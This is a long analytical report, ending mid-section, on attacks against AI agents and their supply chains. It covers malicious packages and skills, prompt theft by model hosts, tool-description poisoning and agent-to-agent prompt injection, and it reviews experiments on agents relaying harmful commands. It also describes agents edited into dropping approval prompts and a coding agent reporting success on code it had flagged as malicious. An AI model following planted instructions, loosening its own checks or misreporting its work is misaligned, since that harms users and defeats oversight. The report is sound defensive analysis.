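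That limit was a matter of luck, and without it a thief could have collected data from any affected machine for as long as the bad version stayed installed. Removing the package from PyPI does not rebuild the affected environments or replace credentials that may have been exposed. Microsoft advises its customers to do both, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026).

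### A mail tool that copied every message

The LiteLLM and Microsoft attackers published under names that others had made trustworthy, whereas the developer of postmark-mcp built up the trust first. Postmark sends email for companies, and postmark-mcp was a third-party MCP server, distributed through npm, that let agents send email through Postmark. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that the first fifteen versions had worked as described and that the next one secretly sent a copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

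A company that inspected the tool before adopting it would have found nothing wrong. Its agents then had legitimate reasons to choose the tool and to write the messages. The tool sent them with the company's own permission to use Postmark, and the intended recipients got them, so no one had a reason to complain. An extra copy of a message is harder to notice than a diverted payment, which leaves a bill unpaid.

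The agents played a small part in this leak. An ordinary program that sent its mail through the same server would have leaked the same messages. Agents add to the exposure because they may decide for themselves what to put in an email. An assistant that emailed contract summaries or passwords would have sent those to the developer as well.

npm's check on the publisher's account would have been no help either. The account really did belong to the developer, who had simply stopped being honest. Unlike Alice in Christianson's garage example, these users weren't relying on someone else's good experience. Their own experience of the tool was out of date after one update.

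### ClawHavoc and other malicious skills

A skill is a folder that an agent uses to do a particular job. It contains instructions in ordinary language and sometimes programs to run. The agent loads the skill when it seems relevant to a request. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard two months later. Several dozen agent products now use it.

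Skills make the separation between code and text much less useful. A package contains code that a machine runs, and an invoice contains text that an agent should treat as information, but a skill contains text that the agent is supposed to follow. A filter that looks for instructions will therefore find them in every legitimate skill.

Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, the main skill marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, in late January 2026. On 1 February it disclosed a coordinated campaign, since named ClawHavoc. By 5 February, further analysis had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 (57%). The skills stole passwords, keys to AI services and cryptocurrency wallets.

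Publishing a skill required little more than an instruction file and an account at least a week old. The attackers chose names close to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings, so their versions ranked above the real ones. Li and colleagues observe that when nobody verifies publishers' identities, popularity is the only remaining sign of quality, and the attackers could fake it.

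Relying on ratings is a form of second-hand trust, and an automated account that posts ratings does not meet Alfano's condition that the adviser be a good judge of the task.

A second campaign ran throughout July on another marketplace, skills.sh. One malicious skill reached more than 1.7 million installations before the platforms removed it in early August. It collected credentials from developers' computers, build systems and agents' workspaces. As with LiteLLM's downloads, the number of installations is not a count of people or companies, and fake activity could have inflated it.

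The platforms took the skill down within twelve hours of being told, but copies remained in other repositories, in mirrored listings, and on the computers of everyone who had installed it. A skill is a folder of files, and the standard includes no way to notify an agent that the publisher or marketplace has withdrawn one. In the ConnectWise case, Microsoft's servers could refuse new tokens to a disabled application. No server does a similar check for skills, so each user has to find and delete a withdrawn one.

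### Prompts stolen from firms the customers never chose

At almost every step, an agent sends its model the text it is working on, including documents, earlier results and sometimes credentials. Whoever runs the model can read that text. Many companies reach their models through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to outside hosting firms, so the customer may have no contract with the company that runs the model.

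The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that Dragos, a security company, found intruders in three firms. The earliest break-in was in mid-July. None of the three firms knew until Dragos told them in the autumn.

Between July and November, Dragos planted about two million prompts containing unique web links and credentials, and the researchers watched for anyone who used them. The largest theft involved a couple of hundred Amazon cloud keys. Dragos had sent each key in only one request, to one hosting firm, so when a stranger tried a key, the researchers knew where it had leaked. Every request they sent to that firm during a few short periods in late October had been stolen.

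The planted keys provide stronger evidence than most incident reports do, because Dragos did not have to reconstruct the theft from incomplete logs. They also worked as an alarm that didn't depend on the hosting firm, so Dragos could detect a breach that the victim had missed. This partly addresses the problem of undiscovered intrusions. The figures don't give a rate of breaches per hosting firm or count the real customers affected, though Dragos considers it almost certain that the intruders copied those customers' requests too.

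Some of the stolen requests carried a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which a host is not supposed to store prompts. That setting doesn't prevent an intruder from copying requests as they arrive, and this intruder was copying some before any model had processed them.

On 22 November OpenRouter said it had removed three providers, withdrawn the privacy setting from 125 of the connections it offers, and notified all customers who might be affected. The research found no breach of OpenRouter itself, but its customers were exposed through a firm that OpenRouter, not the customers, had selected.

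OpenRouter's customers could know that other firms would handle their requests, but Dragos also found a router that forwarded some of its traffic to a marketplace without telling its customers. Sellers there offered models at the lowest prices, then logged and kept the traffic they received. One seller, working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them. The same machine tested a planted Amazon key that had passed through the router. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped forwarding traffic.

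A host can also change what it receives. One marketplace seller added about 1,000 tokens of hidden text to every prompt. If the assistant in the invoice example unknowingly used that seller's model, its input would include text from someone the finance manager had never heard of. A dishonest seller could use that text, or alter the reply, to change an account number. Dragos found data theft, not altered payments, but a host in the same position in the chain could do either.

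Other data passed along the chain without a break-in. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened secret links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as private. Prompts sent to American firms that host the lab's models set off the same activity, so choosing an American host did not reliably keep data away from the lab.

### The five questions in these cases

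| Case | What the receiver accepted | What it checked | Whose authority the harm used | Hops from entry to harm | Detection and revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | A scanner, then a new release | LiteLLM's publishing credential, which was valid | That of each machine that installed it | Two, or three through another package | Removed in 40 minutes, but some stolen keys worked months later |
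| LiteLLM, October | A release from LiteLLM's own system | Two approvals, both made with stolen tokens | The GitHub owner's, then each user's | One between organisations, after several steps inside LiteLLM | Frozen on PyPI in under two hours, with users left to replace their keys |
| agent-framework | A new release as Microsoft's | Not established | That of each machine that installed it | One | Removed in under an hour |
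| postmark-mcp | An update to a working tool | The developer's account, which was genuine | Each user's permission to send email | One | Found by an outside security company |
| ClawHavoc | Skills with good ratings | That the account was a week old | That of each user running the agent | One | Found by an outside audit, with installed copies left in place |
| OpenRouter's hosts | A promise to handle prompts privately | Little that could reveal an intruder | That of any credential in a prompt | Two from customer to host | Up to four months, through planted secrets |

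In every row but the last, something harmful moved from a supplier towards its users. In the last row, OpenRouter's customers sent their own secrets towards the intruder in their requests, so checking what they installed would have made no difference.

These attacks closely resemble the older ones. The releases that stole developers' credentials fed the same cycle of credential theft as Shai-Hulud, and LiteLLM's GitHub token, like the credentials in the Salesloft Drift case, had more permissions than it needed. Short exposure didn't always limit the harm, because automated systems install new versions and thieves test newly stolen keys within hours.

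### How many attacks passed through an agent's own reading

Five of the six cases in the table did not depend on a mistake by a language model. ClawHavoc did, but only in part. Some of its skills installed ordinary password-stealing programs. Others contained instructions for the agent to find credentials and send them out, so the theft depended on the agent following those instructions.

These cases therefore include one clearly documented criminal campaign in which agents carried out the abuse. The July campaign on skills.sh may be a second. It spread through instructions that agents load, but Li and colleagues' account doesn't establish how much of the stealing the agents did and how much ordinary programs did.

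Li and colleagues analyse seven skill incidents, and the other five were researchers' demonstrations or discoveries of flaws. They found no documented case of an attack spreading from one agent to another through skills. They considered only skills, so the total across all agent products is probably higher. AI developers also reported in 2026 that agents had sometimes exceeded their instructions with no attacker involved.

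A low count of reported attacks that use malicious instructions is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A malicious package leaves a file that other companies can search for, and PyPI can list the exact versions affected. An agent that follows a malicious instruction may leave only a series of permitted actions in its log, which investigators may attribute to an ordinary mistake. Attackers also have little reason to try anything subtler while stolen tokens and unpinned packages still work this well.

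## Demonstrated weaknesses in agent products

Security researchers have also attacked agent products in their own tests, with no known victims. In five of these demonstrations, an agent relied on something it had no good way to check: a message from another agent, a settings file, a tool's description or the name of a software package.

### Messages from other agents

In October 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what happens when an agent delegates work to a malicious third-party agent. A financial assistant, which could see a user's portfolio and buy shares, asked a remote research assistant for market news over A2A. Before returning the news, the research assistant sent instructions of its own. The financial assistant followed them and bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for.

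Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling. A2A lets a remote agent converse with the agent that delegated to it while it works, and the financial assistant treated everything in that conversation as part of the delegated task. In a companion test, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. The log from this test contains 17 entries between the original request and the final answer.

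The researchers saw these exchanges because they were using a developer's interface. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the news summary. Similarly, the hacker let the sales manager at Beau Townsend Ford see only the emails that wouldn't alert him.

Unit 42 wrote both agents itself, using Google's Agent Development Kit, according to eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue*. The test therefore shows what the toolkit and protocol allow, but not whether a real broker's assistant would have bought the shares. Unit 42 also assumed the attacker knew about the share-buying tool, though its companion test shows how an attacker could find this out. Unit 42 thinks the risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents.

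A remote agent can also influence a client before they exchange any messages. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) simulates a hotel-booking system in which a host agent reads other agents' cards to decide which agent gets a task. The text of each card goes to the same model that interprets the user's request, so whoever writes a card can include instructions to that model. A signature on the card identifies its author but doesn't make the text safe to follow.

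The agents in the next demonstration all worked for one organisation and were part of Now Assist, a commercial product from ServiceNow. Companies use ServiceNow to handle IT requests and other internal work. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records.

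Costello then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket containing an injected instruction. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the agent recruited the second agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket. In other tests, the agents gave the attacker an administrator's role or emailed records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

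In Costello's main test, the person who filed the ticket had few privileges, but both agents were acting for the administrator, because Now Assist agents run with the authority of whoever starts them unless a customer configures them differently. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* instead describes the attack as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. As with Hardy's compiler, the access rules worked as designed, blocking the attacker's direct request but allowing the same request from the administrator's agents. The stricter rule that David C cites would have stopped the attack, because an agent reading the ticket would have had only the permissions of the person who filed it.

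The ticket agent could use the record agent without anyone having decided to allow it. When a company publishes agents to the same channel, Now Assist puts them in the same team and marks them as discoverable by other agents. The standard language models support this discovery, and an orchestrator looks for an agent on the team that can do the job. Costello found that even administrators often don't know this is happening.

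### Settings files

Coding agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Willison (2025) describes security researcher Johann Rehberger's work on GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, two coding agents that developers may run on the same computer.

Rehberger showed that injected text could make Copilot edit its own settings so that it no longer asked the user to approve its actions. Vendors responded by restricting agents' access to their own settings, but one agent could still edit another's. *Cross-Agent Attack* (2025) describes how an attacker can mislead one agent into changing a second agent's configuration file. When the user next starts the second agent, it loads the altered file and can run the attacker's code. It can then loosen the restrictions on the first agent.

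The second agent trusts the file because it is in the right place on the developer's computer. Trusting files by location was reasonable when only the developer and a few ordinary programs could write there. Neither agent needs to know that the other exists, and their makers may be competitors. A filter on messages between agents would not help, because the agents send each other no messages.

*Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) describes experiments with the same technique in March 2026, about six months after Rehberger's demonstration. The attack still worked, although agents had become better at protecting their own settings. Kaplan found Rehberger's work only after writing up his own, so the two results are independent and provide stronger evidence than a single demonstration. Willison responded to Rehberger's finding by saying he should start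 running such agents in a locked-down container, which keeps them away from the rest of the computer. That helps most if each agent has its own container, because two agents that share one can still reach each other's files.

### Tool descriptions

An agent learns what an MCP tool does by reading a description from the tool's server. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer connected an agent to two servers. One, which was trusted, could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to an attacker and offered a harmless trivia tool.

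The user approved the trivia tool. The next time its server started, the server supplied a different description containing instructions for the agent to use the WhatsApp tool differently. The agent then sent the user's chat history to a number the attacker had chosen. The attack only required the agent to read the description, not to call the trivia tool.

WhatsApp's encryption gave no protection because the agent was sending messages from the user's own account. Isolating the attacker's server would not have helped, because its code did nothing harmful. MCP's rule against accepting another service's token didn't apply, because every token went to the service it was meant for. Willison judged this case more worrying than a malicious tool that steals data when an agent calls it.

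The agent asked the user to confirm the message before sending it, but the confirmation window identified the recipient only by phone number and showed only the beginning of the text, leaving the stolen messages out of view. This weakens the common recommendation to rely on human confirmation. AppOmni advises companies to have a person supervise any tool that can change records or send email, and Unit 42 wants confirmation to take place outside anything the model can influence. The WhatsApp confirmation appeared in the application's own window and still failed. The approver has to see the complete action and be able to recognise a wrong recipient. A finance manager asked to approve an unfamiliar account number would have the same difficulty.

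Beurer-Kellner and Fischer then repeated the attack without a malicious server, using a single incoming WhatsApp message to make the agent disclose the user's contacts. This was slightly harder, which they suggest may be because developers trained models to give less weight to a tool's results than to its description. If so, controlling a tool's description is more useful to an attacker than controlling the data it returns.

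Five months later, the developer of postmark-mcp also changed a tool after users had come to trust it. This attack changed the program's code rather than its description, but both attacks exploited the way a user's approval of one version of a tool carried over to the next.

### Package names

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs AgentCore, a platform for hosting agents. Its Code Interpreter gives agents an isolated sandbox for running programs, and AWS supplies a helper function that installs Python packages there. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that Sergio Garcia of BeyondTrust, an access-control vendor, found a flaw in this function. It put the package name into a command without checking it properly, so a specially written name could add other commands.

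Garcia's commands ran inside the sandbox and did not escape it, but they could read the temporary credentials of any execution role the customer had attached. An execution role is an AWS identity, and what an attacker could do with its credentials depended on the permissions the customer had granted it.

AWS released a first fix in April 2026, but Garcia found a way around it. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), published on 17 June, announced the original flaw and recommended an upgrade, but every version then available was still vulnerable to Garcia's workaround. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) followed 36 days later with a complete fix, version 1.18.1. It marks the package name as text, so the system can't run it as a command. SQL injection has a similar fix, but the four other demonstrations don't, because they work by misleading a language model.

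*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attack also worked only if text that an attacker could influence reached the helper, the customer was using a vulnerable version, and the sandbox had a role attached. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* notes that the role is optional. If the agent's code doesn't need to use AWS, the customer can leave the role out, and a break-in then yields no credentials.

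AWS told customers who couldn't upgrade not to give the helper any package name that a model had produced. The advice is sound, but it rules out much of the helper's intended use, because an agent that writes code often has to choose its own packages.

Agents can choose badly even when nobody is misleading them. In *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, Zorz (2026) reports that coding agents install discontinued MCP servers because they remember the names from their training data. Some of those servers have serious flaws that nobody will fix. The 3CX employee who installed a retired trading program made the same kind of mistake on one computer, whereas many copies of a coding agent may all make it because they share the same training data.

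### Vendors' replies

| Demonstration | Response | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Session smuggling over A2A | Unit 42 found no flaw in the protocol that needed fixing | Protection is up to whoever builds each agent |
| Now Assist | ServiceNow said the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation | Customers have to choose safer settings |
| Coding agents' settings | Vendors restricted agents' access to their own settings | The attack through a second agent still worked in March 2026 |
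| Changed tool description | No single product was at fault | Protection depends on whether the agent's software asks for approval again after a change |
| AgentCore package names | AWS issued two fixes | Closed in version 1.18.1, still open in older copies |

ServiceNow's reply is accurate, if incomplete, because its agents did what it had designed them to do when they found each other, shared work and used the administrator's authority. Costello agrees that this wasn't a bug, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). One advantage of a configuration weakness is that a customer can remove it at once, without waiting for a new version. ServiceNow also can't know in advance which agents a customer wants to work together. Costello recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and having a person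 supervise powerful tools.

Still, ServiceNow chose the defaults, and a customer who never opens the settings page gets them. Calling a behaviour intended also makes the risk harder for customers to find. AWS gave each package-name flaw a public identification number, a severity score and a list of affected versions, so a company's security software can search for vulnerable copies. A risky default normally gets none of these, so an administrator has to read the documentation, recognise the problem and check each team of agents by hand.

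A vendor can also change a product without accepting that the reported problem is a vulnerability. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes another attack on AgentCore, which the security company Zenity published in October 2026. Anyone able to chat with one public agent could obtain its AWS credentials with a single message. The default role behind those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including private conversations and stored keys. AWS doesn't consider this a vulnerability, but according to Zenity it narrowed the default role between June and the end of September. That change helped customers more than a clearer manual would have, at least those who rely on the default role.

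Rehberger is more critical of vendors in general. In August 2025 he published a series of flaws in coding agents. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) notes that vendors had fixed many of them, but some vendors hadn't responded. Rehberger's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), which collects the most severe of these flaws, argues that the industry is coming to accept insecure designs as normal and leaving users to deal with the results. The Now Assist case fits that description fairly well, but the package-name case doesn't, since AWS repaired its own code twice.

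### From possibility to frequency

One successful demonstration refutes a claim that an attack can't work. It doesn't show how often the attack succeeds, partly because researchers rarely publish their failed attempts and partly because they choose the conditions. Controlled experiments can measure how often attacks succeed against different models, but not how many companies are exposed, which depends on how those companies have set up their agents.

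SecurityBrief US reports that 8,400 businesses use ServiceNow. Costello's attack can work against those that use Now Assist agents, put a powerful agent in the same team as one that reads outsiders' text, and let the powerful agent act without supervision. AppOmni hasn't published a measured figure for how many businesses are exposed, so this estimate uses a made-up assumption that a third of customers meet each condition. About 310 businesses are exposed if the conditions are independent, and 2,800 if the same third meets all three. The second assumption may be closer to the truth, because companies keen to automate are likely to do all three.

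AppOmni also had a reason to stress the danger, because in November 2025 it announced a product that blocks prompt injection in Now Assist (AppOmni, 2025). Palo Alto Networks, Invariant Labs and BeyondTrust sell security products too. These companies' commercial interest is little reason to doubt that the attacks work, since vendors and other researchers can try them, but it is a better reason to be wary of adjectives such as "alarming" and of any suggestion that an attack is common.

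The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that attackers aren't exploiting these weaknesses, because such attacks can be hard to notice. Unit 42 had not seen criminals use session smuggling when it published, but the attack leaves the user with an ordinary-looking answer. On AgentCore, an attacker's activity with stolen credentials can resemble the application's normal work. BeyondTrust also found that AWS's main audit log records by default when someone creates a Code Interpreter, but not when someone opens a session or runs code in it. To see what ran there, a customer has to have turned on further logging beforehand.

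## Controlled experiments on trust between agents

By repeating an attack under different conditions, researchers can test whether agents really are more obedient to each other than to people or documents.

### The same instruction from a user, a document and a peer

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) instructed 18 models to install a program that would give an attacker control of the computer. They sent the same instruction by three routes. The models, all in use in July 2025, included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models.

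In the direct test, the user gave the instruction to an agent that could run commands on the computer, and 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) carried it out. In the document test, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent looked for the answer in a collection that included a document with a hidden instruction. Fifteen models (83.3%) followed it. In the peer test, the agent that read the document couldn't run commands, but it could call a second agent that could. All 18 models installed the program when another agent passed on the request.

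Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused the instruction when it appeared in a document, and Llama 4 also refused it when it came from the user. All three followed it when it came from a peer agent. In the document and peer tests, the user usually still got a correct answer to the original question, so nothing looked wrong to them. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and suggest that safety training mainly covers interactions with people.

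The three percentages understate the differences between the models. The researchers tried six versions of the harmful prompt on each model, up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. If each of 18 independent attempts had only a 15% chance of success, the model would still have about a 95% chance of being counted as vulnerable. The paper's appendix lists the result for each version, which allows a finer comparison.

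| Route | Models that gave way at least once | Share of the 108 model-and-prompt pairs that succeeded | Models that gave way with a restricted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the user | 17 of 18 | About 74% | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden in a document | 15 of 18 | About 58% | 3 of 3 |
| Relayed by a peer agent | 18 of 18 | About 81% | 0 of 3 |

By this count, the peer route scored 23 points higher than the document route but only 7 points higher than the direct route. The difference was much larger for some models. Claude 4 Opus gave in to two of the six versions when they came from a user, one from a document and five from a peer.

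### Other differences between the three tests

Lupinacci and colleagues built the agents the same way in each test, and say that this isolated trust between agents as the only relevant factor. But the tests also differed in wording, role and division of work.

In the direct and document tests, the harmful command came inside a message that pressed the agent to obey. When one agent called another, it passed on only the command, so the second agent never saw the pressure. Models that refused usually did so because they recognised malicious intent, and a pushy message is good evidence of it. A model could therefore apply the same standard to users and peers and still refuse users more often, because the peer's request looked more normal.

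The second agent's standing instructions also described it as an assistant that other agents call on to complete operations, so running commands for them was its job.

The division of work between agents may matter most. In the document test, one agent both read the suspicious text and had the power to act on it. In the peer test, the agent that read the text couldn't act on it, so the request went to a second agent that hadn't seen the text. Without that context, the second agent would be more likely to comply even if it gave no special weight to requests from agents.

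A cleaner experiment would send the same bare command to the same agent with the same standing instructions, and vary only whether the message was labelled as from a user or another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The researchers also tested agents with weaker tools, using GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agents had only a tool for checking whether another computer responds, the direct and document attacks still worked on all three models, because the agent passed the harmful command to the tool along with the address. The peer attack failed on all three, because the second agent took only the address it needed. When the researchers replaced this tool with a file-search tool that can also start other programs, the peer attack worked again on all three, so the second agent's tools mattered at least as much as the source of the request.

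The experiment is good evidence that sending a harmful request through a second agent can get around a refusal, but much weaker evidence that models trust other agents simply because they are agents. A company that wants to prevent the harm needs to address the bypass whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If it is misplaced trust, training a model to be warier of agents might help. If it is lost context, the second agent needs to know where the request came from.

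Newer work supports the document result more than the peer result. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), researchers planted instructions in project documentation, and agents from all four tested model families followed the instructions. The researchers see no easy fix because agents are supposed to follow documentation, and they leave trust between agents to future work. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) reports 104 verified vulnerabilities across 11 agents that rely on third-party skills. Neither study repeated the peer test, so the 100% figure is best read as a result about models from July 2025.

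### False reports from sub-agents

An orchestrator also has to decide what to do with its sub-agents' reports. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this in three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The experiments used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family, and changed the frameworks' default settings as little as possible.

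In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page that an attacker controlled. The page led the sub-agent that read it to return a false report about the task's state. In response, the system had an agent run the attacker's code.

This worked between 45% and 64% of the time, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator, according to the paper's averages across models. Those averages are approximate, since weighting each model equally gives about 49% to 77%. Rates for individual models ranged from 2% to 100%. Older prompt injections, which the researchers tried for comparison, almost never worked.

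The contrast was clearest for GPT-4o. It never ran the harmful code when a user openly asked for it, but it did so in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the framework, when the request arrived through a false report. As in the peer test, the requests differed in wording as well as route, since the open request was plainly dangerous and the report looked routine. But the disguise is part of what this experiment tests, because an orchestrator has to act on reports of errors and obstacles to be useful, and an attacker who can write such a report can steer it.

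Triedman and colleagues call the sub-agent a confused deputy because it turns an attacker's request into what looks like the output of a trusted agent. This differs slightly from Hardy's compiler, which misused its own permission to write files. The sub-agent that reads the web page may have no dangerous permissions. It makes the attacker's request look credible to another agent, which has the permissions to carry it out.

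The logs also include cases where an agent noticed the danger but the system went ahead anyway. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, one agent refused to write harmful code, another wrote some with a comment that nobody should run it, and a third ran it. The paper doesn't count how often this happened. The lawyer in *Bile* made a similar mistake when he recognised a false email and deleted it without warning the other side.

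### Instructions that copy themselves

A planted instruction has to survive several handovers to reach the end of a longer chain. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent in each chain read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote the reply. The study compared an instruction that told each agent to pass it on with one that didn't. It used 360 pairings of a user's request with an attack meant to spread scams, false content or malicious links.

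When every agent could read the full history of messages, the self-copying instruction succeeded about 14% more often than the plain one on GPT-4o, and roughly three times as often on GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the history, the self-copying instruction succeeded about 20% less often than with full sharing. The plain instruction rarely got past the second agent.

Stealing data was harder, because at least three agents had to cooperate: one to read the planted text, one to fetch the records and one to send them out. In systems with shared history and more than three agents, the plain instruction worked slightly better than the self-copying one. Lee and Tiwari think this is because copying the instruction was an extra task that each agent could fail.

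GPT-4o, the stronger model, was not safer overall than GPT-3.5. In their breakdown of failed attacks, Lee and Tiwari report that GPT-4o ignored 66% of the self-copying instructions, against 9% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 often spoiled the attack by accident, for example by copying the instruction incompletely or by doing nothing. When GPT-4o accepted an instruction, it carried it out and passed it on more accurately than GPT-3.5 did. Results from two models made by one company can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to assume that more capable models make a chain safer.

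Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents paired off at random to talk, with one agent infected at the start. The instruction reached every agent after 4.7 turns on average in a town of 10, and after about 10.7 in a town of 50. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so reaching all 50 would take at least six turns, about half the time it took in the simulation.

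*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a related experiment in which one image, given to a single agent, spread to more than a million others. According to the survey, attackers in this and two similar studies needed no access to the channels between agents, because the compromised agents' ordinary messages carried the attack.

### Chain length and shared history

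In a simple chain, where each agent sees only what the previous one passes on, a planted instruction has to survive every hop. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each hop, it has a 51% chance of surviving three and a 26% chance of surviving six. A longer chain therefore offers some protection against planted instructions, even though it has more places where one could enter.

Shared history removes much of that protection because the last agent can read the original instruction, whatever the agents in between did with it. This explains why Lee and Tiwari's attacks succeeded more often with full sharing. But designers face a tradeoff, since Lupinacci's second agent might have benefited from more context. Passing on the source of a request, but not all the text from that source, would avoid some of this conflict.

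In the simulated town, the infection's spread depended as much on memory as on contact. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model rated them. The planted text included a passage that made the model give it the highest rating. Without that passage, GPT-4o rated the text 1.9 out of 10 on average, agents stopped recalling it, and the infection died out after three turns. This matches the branching calculation, in which an attack below the threshold tends to fade.

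### What summaries remove and keep

A summary can weaken an attack by leaving out the planted instructions. Lee and Tiwari's chains included a summarising agent, but their results don't show how often summaries removed planted instructions, because they don't separate that agent's effect from the others'. Some attacks failed because they were copied incompletely, which shows that rewording at a handover can also weaken an attack. In the restricted-tool test, the second agent had a similar effect when it kept the address but dropped the command.

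Handovers also lose useful text. The coding agent's warnings in CrewAI never reached the orchestrator, which received only a report of success.

A good summary of an invoice should leave out any instruction to the reader but keep the payee, the amount and the account number. A false account number would therefore survive, because it looks like information the next agent needs. This suggests that summarising would protect the assistant in the invoice example better from planted commands than from planted facts, although these experiments didn't test a false account number.

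### Errors in different team structures

Honest mistakes can also pass from agent to agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared single agents with four team structures. The current version covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks. All configurations had the same tools and a similar computing budget.

The study used the agents' logs to estimate "error amplification", the extra work that coordination failures caused. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents, whose answers the system simply combined, and 4.4 for teams with a central orchestrator. This doesn't mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. They failed 63% of tasks on average, against 53% for single agents and 54% for teams with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3.

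A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if *n* agents make independent errors and any surviving error spoils the result, the chance of failure is at most *n* times that of a single agent. Kim and colleagues' main runs used no more than four agents, so the factor of 17.2 couldn't be a ratio of failure rates under those assumptions. The factor also had no significant effect on performance once they accounted for other aspects of coordination.

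The orchestrator did catch some mistakes. Single agents left out necessary earlier information in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with an orchestrator and 24% for teams of independent agents. But coordination failures, such as misunderstandings, rose from 2% with an orchestrator alone to 12% when agents could also contact each other directly.

This doesn't make an orchestrator a reliable defence against attack. It can notice that two honest agents disagree, but a false report may contradict nothing else it has seen. In Triedman and colleagues' AutoGen tests, one kind of central orchestrator had no independent evidence to compare with the report, and the attack succeeded 58% of the time, the same rate as when the agents took turns in a fixed order.

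### Redirected payments in a simulated market

The closest laboratory counterpart to business email compromise is Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a market of invented restaurants, contractors and customers. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for orders.

To test manipulation, the researchers changed how some businesses described themselves. Some descriptions used false awards, invented reviews or alarming claims about competitors, and others contained prompt injections. The researchers then counted the payments to the manipulative businesses.

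Prompt injection often redirected every payment when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The two open models also paid more to businesses with false credentials or reviews, the same kind of evidence that attackers had faked on ClawHub. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely affected by any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market.

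Agents could resist manipulation and still buy carelessly. Depending on the model and market, they accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, was one of two models that took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A dishonest supplier could exploit this just by answering quickly, and a message filter would have nothing to detect.

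Unlike a BEC fraudster, the manipulative business was competing for a new customer under its own name. New bank details from a familiar address may not look suspicious in the way that false awards and alarming claims do. Sonnet 4.5's good result therefore shows that it could ignore crude pressure, but that ability is little help against a fraud like the one at Don Hinds Ford.

A direct test of BEC would have a known supplier's agent send changed bank details in a polite, ordinary message, and count how often the paying agent confirmed them through another channel. None of the experiments described here measured that.

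### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Trust can also fail when every agent is honest and nobody is attacking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each coder.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Missing a case was fatal, and treating a patient cost $4,000. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

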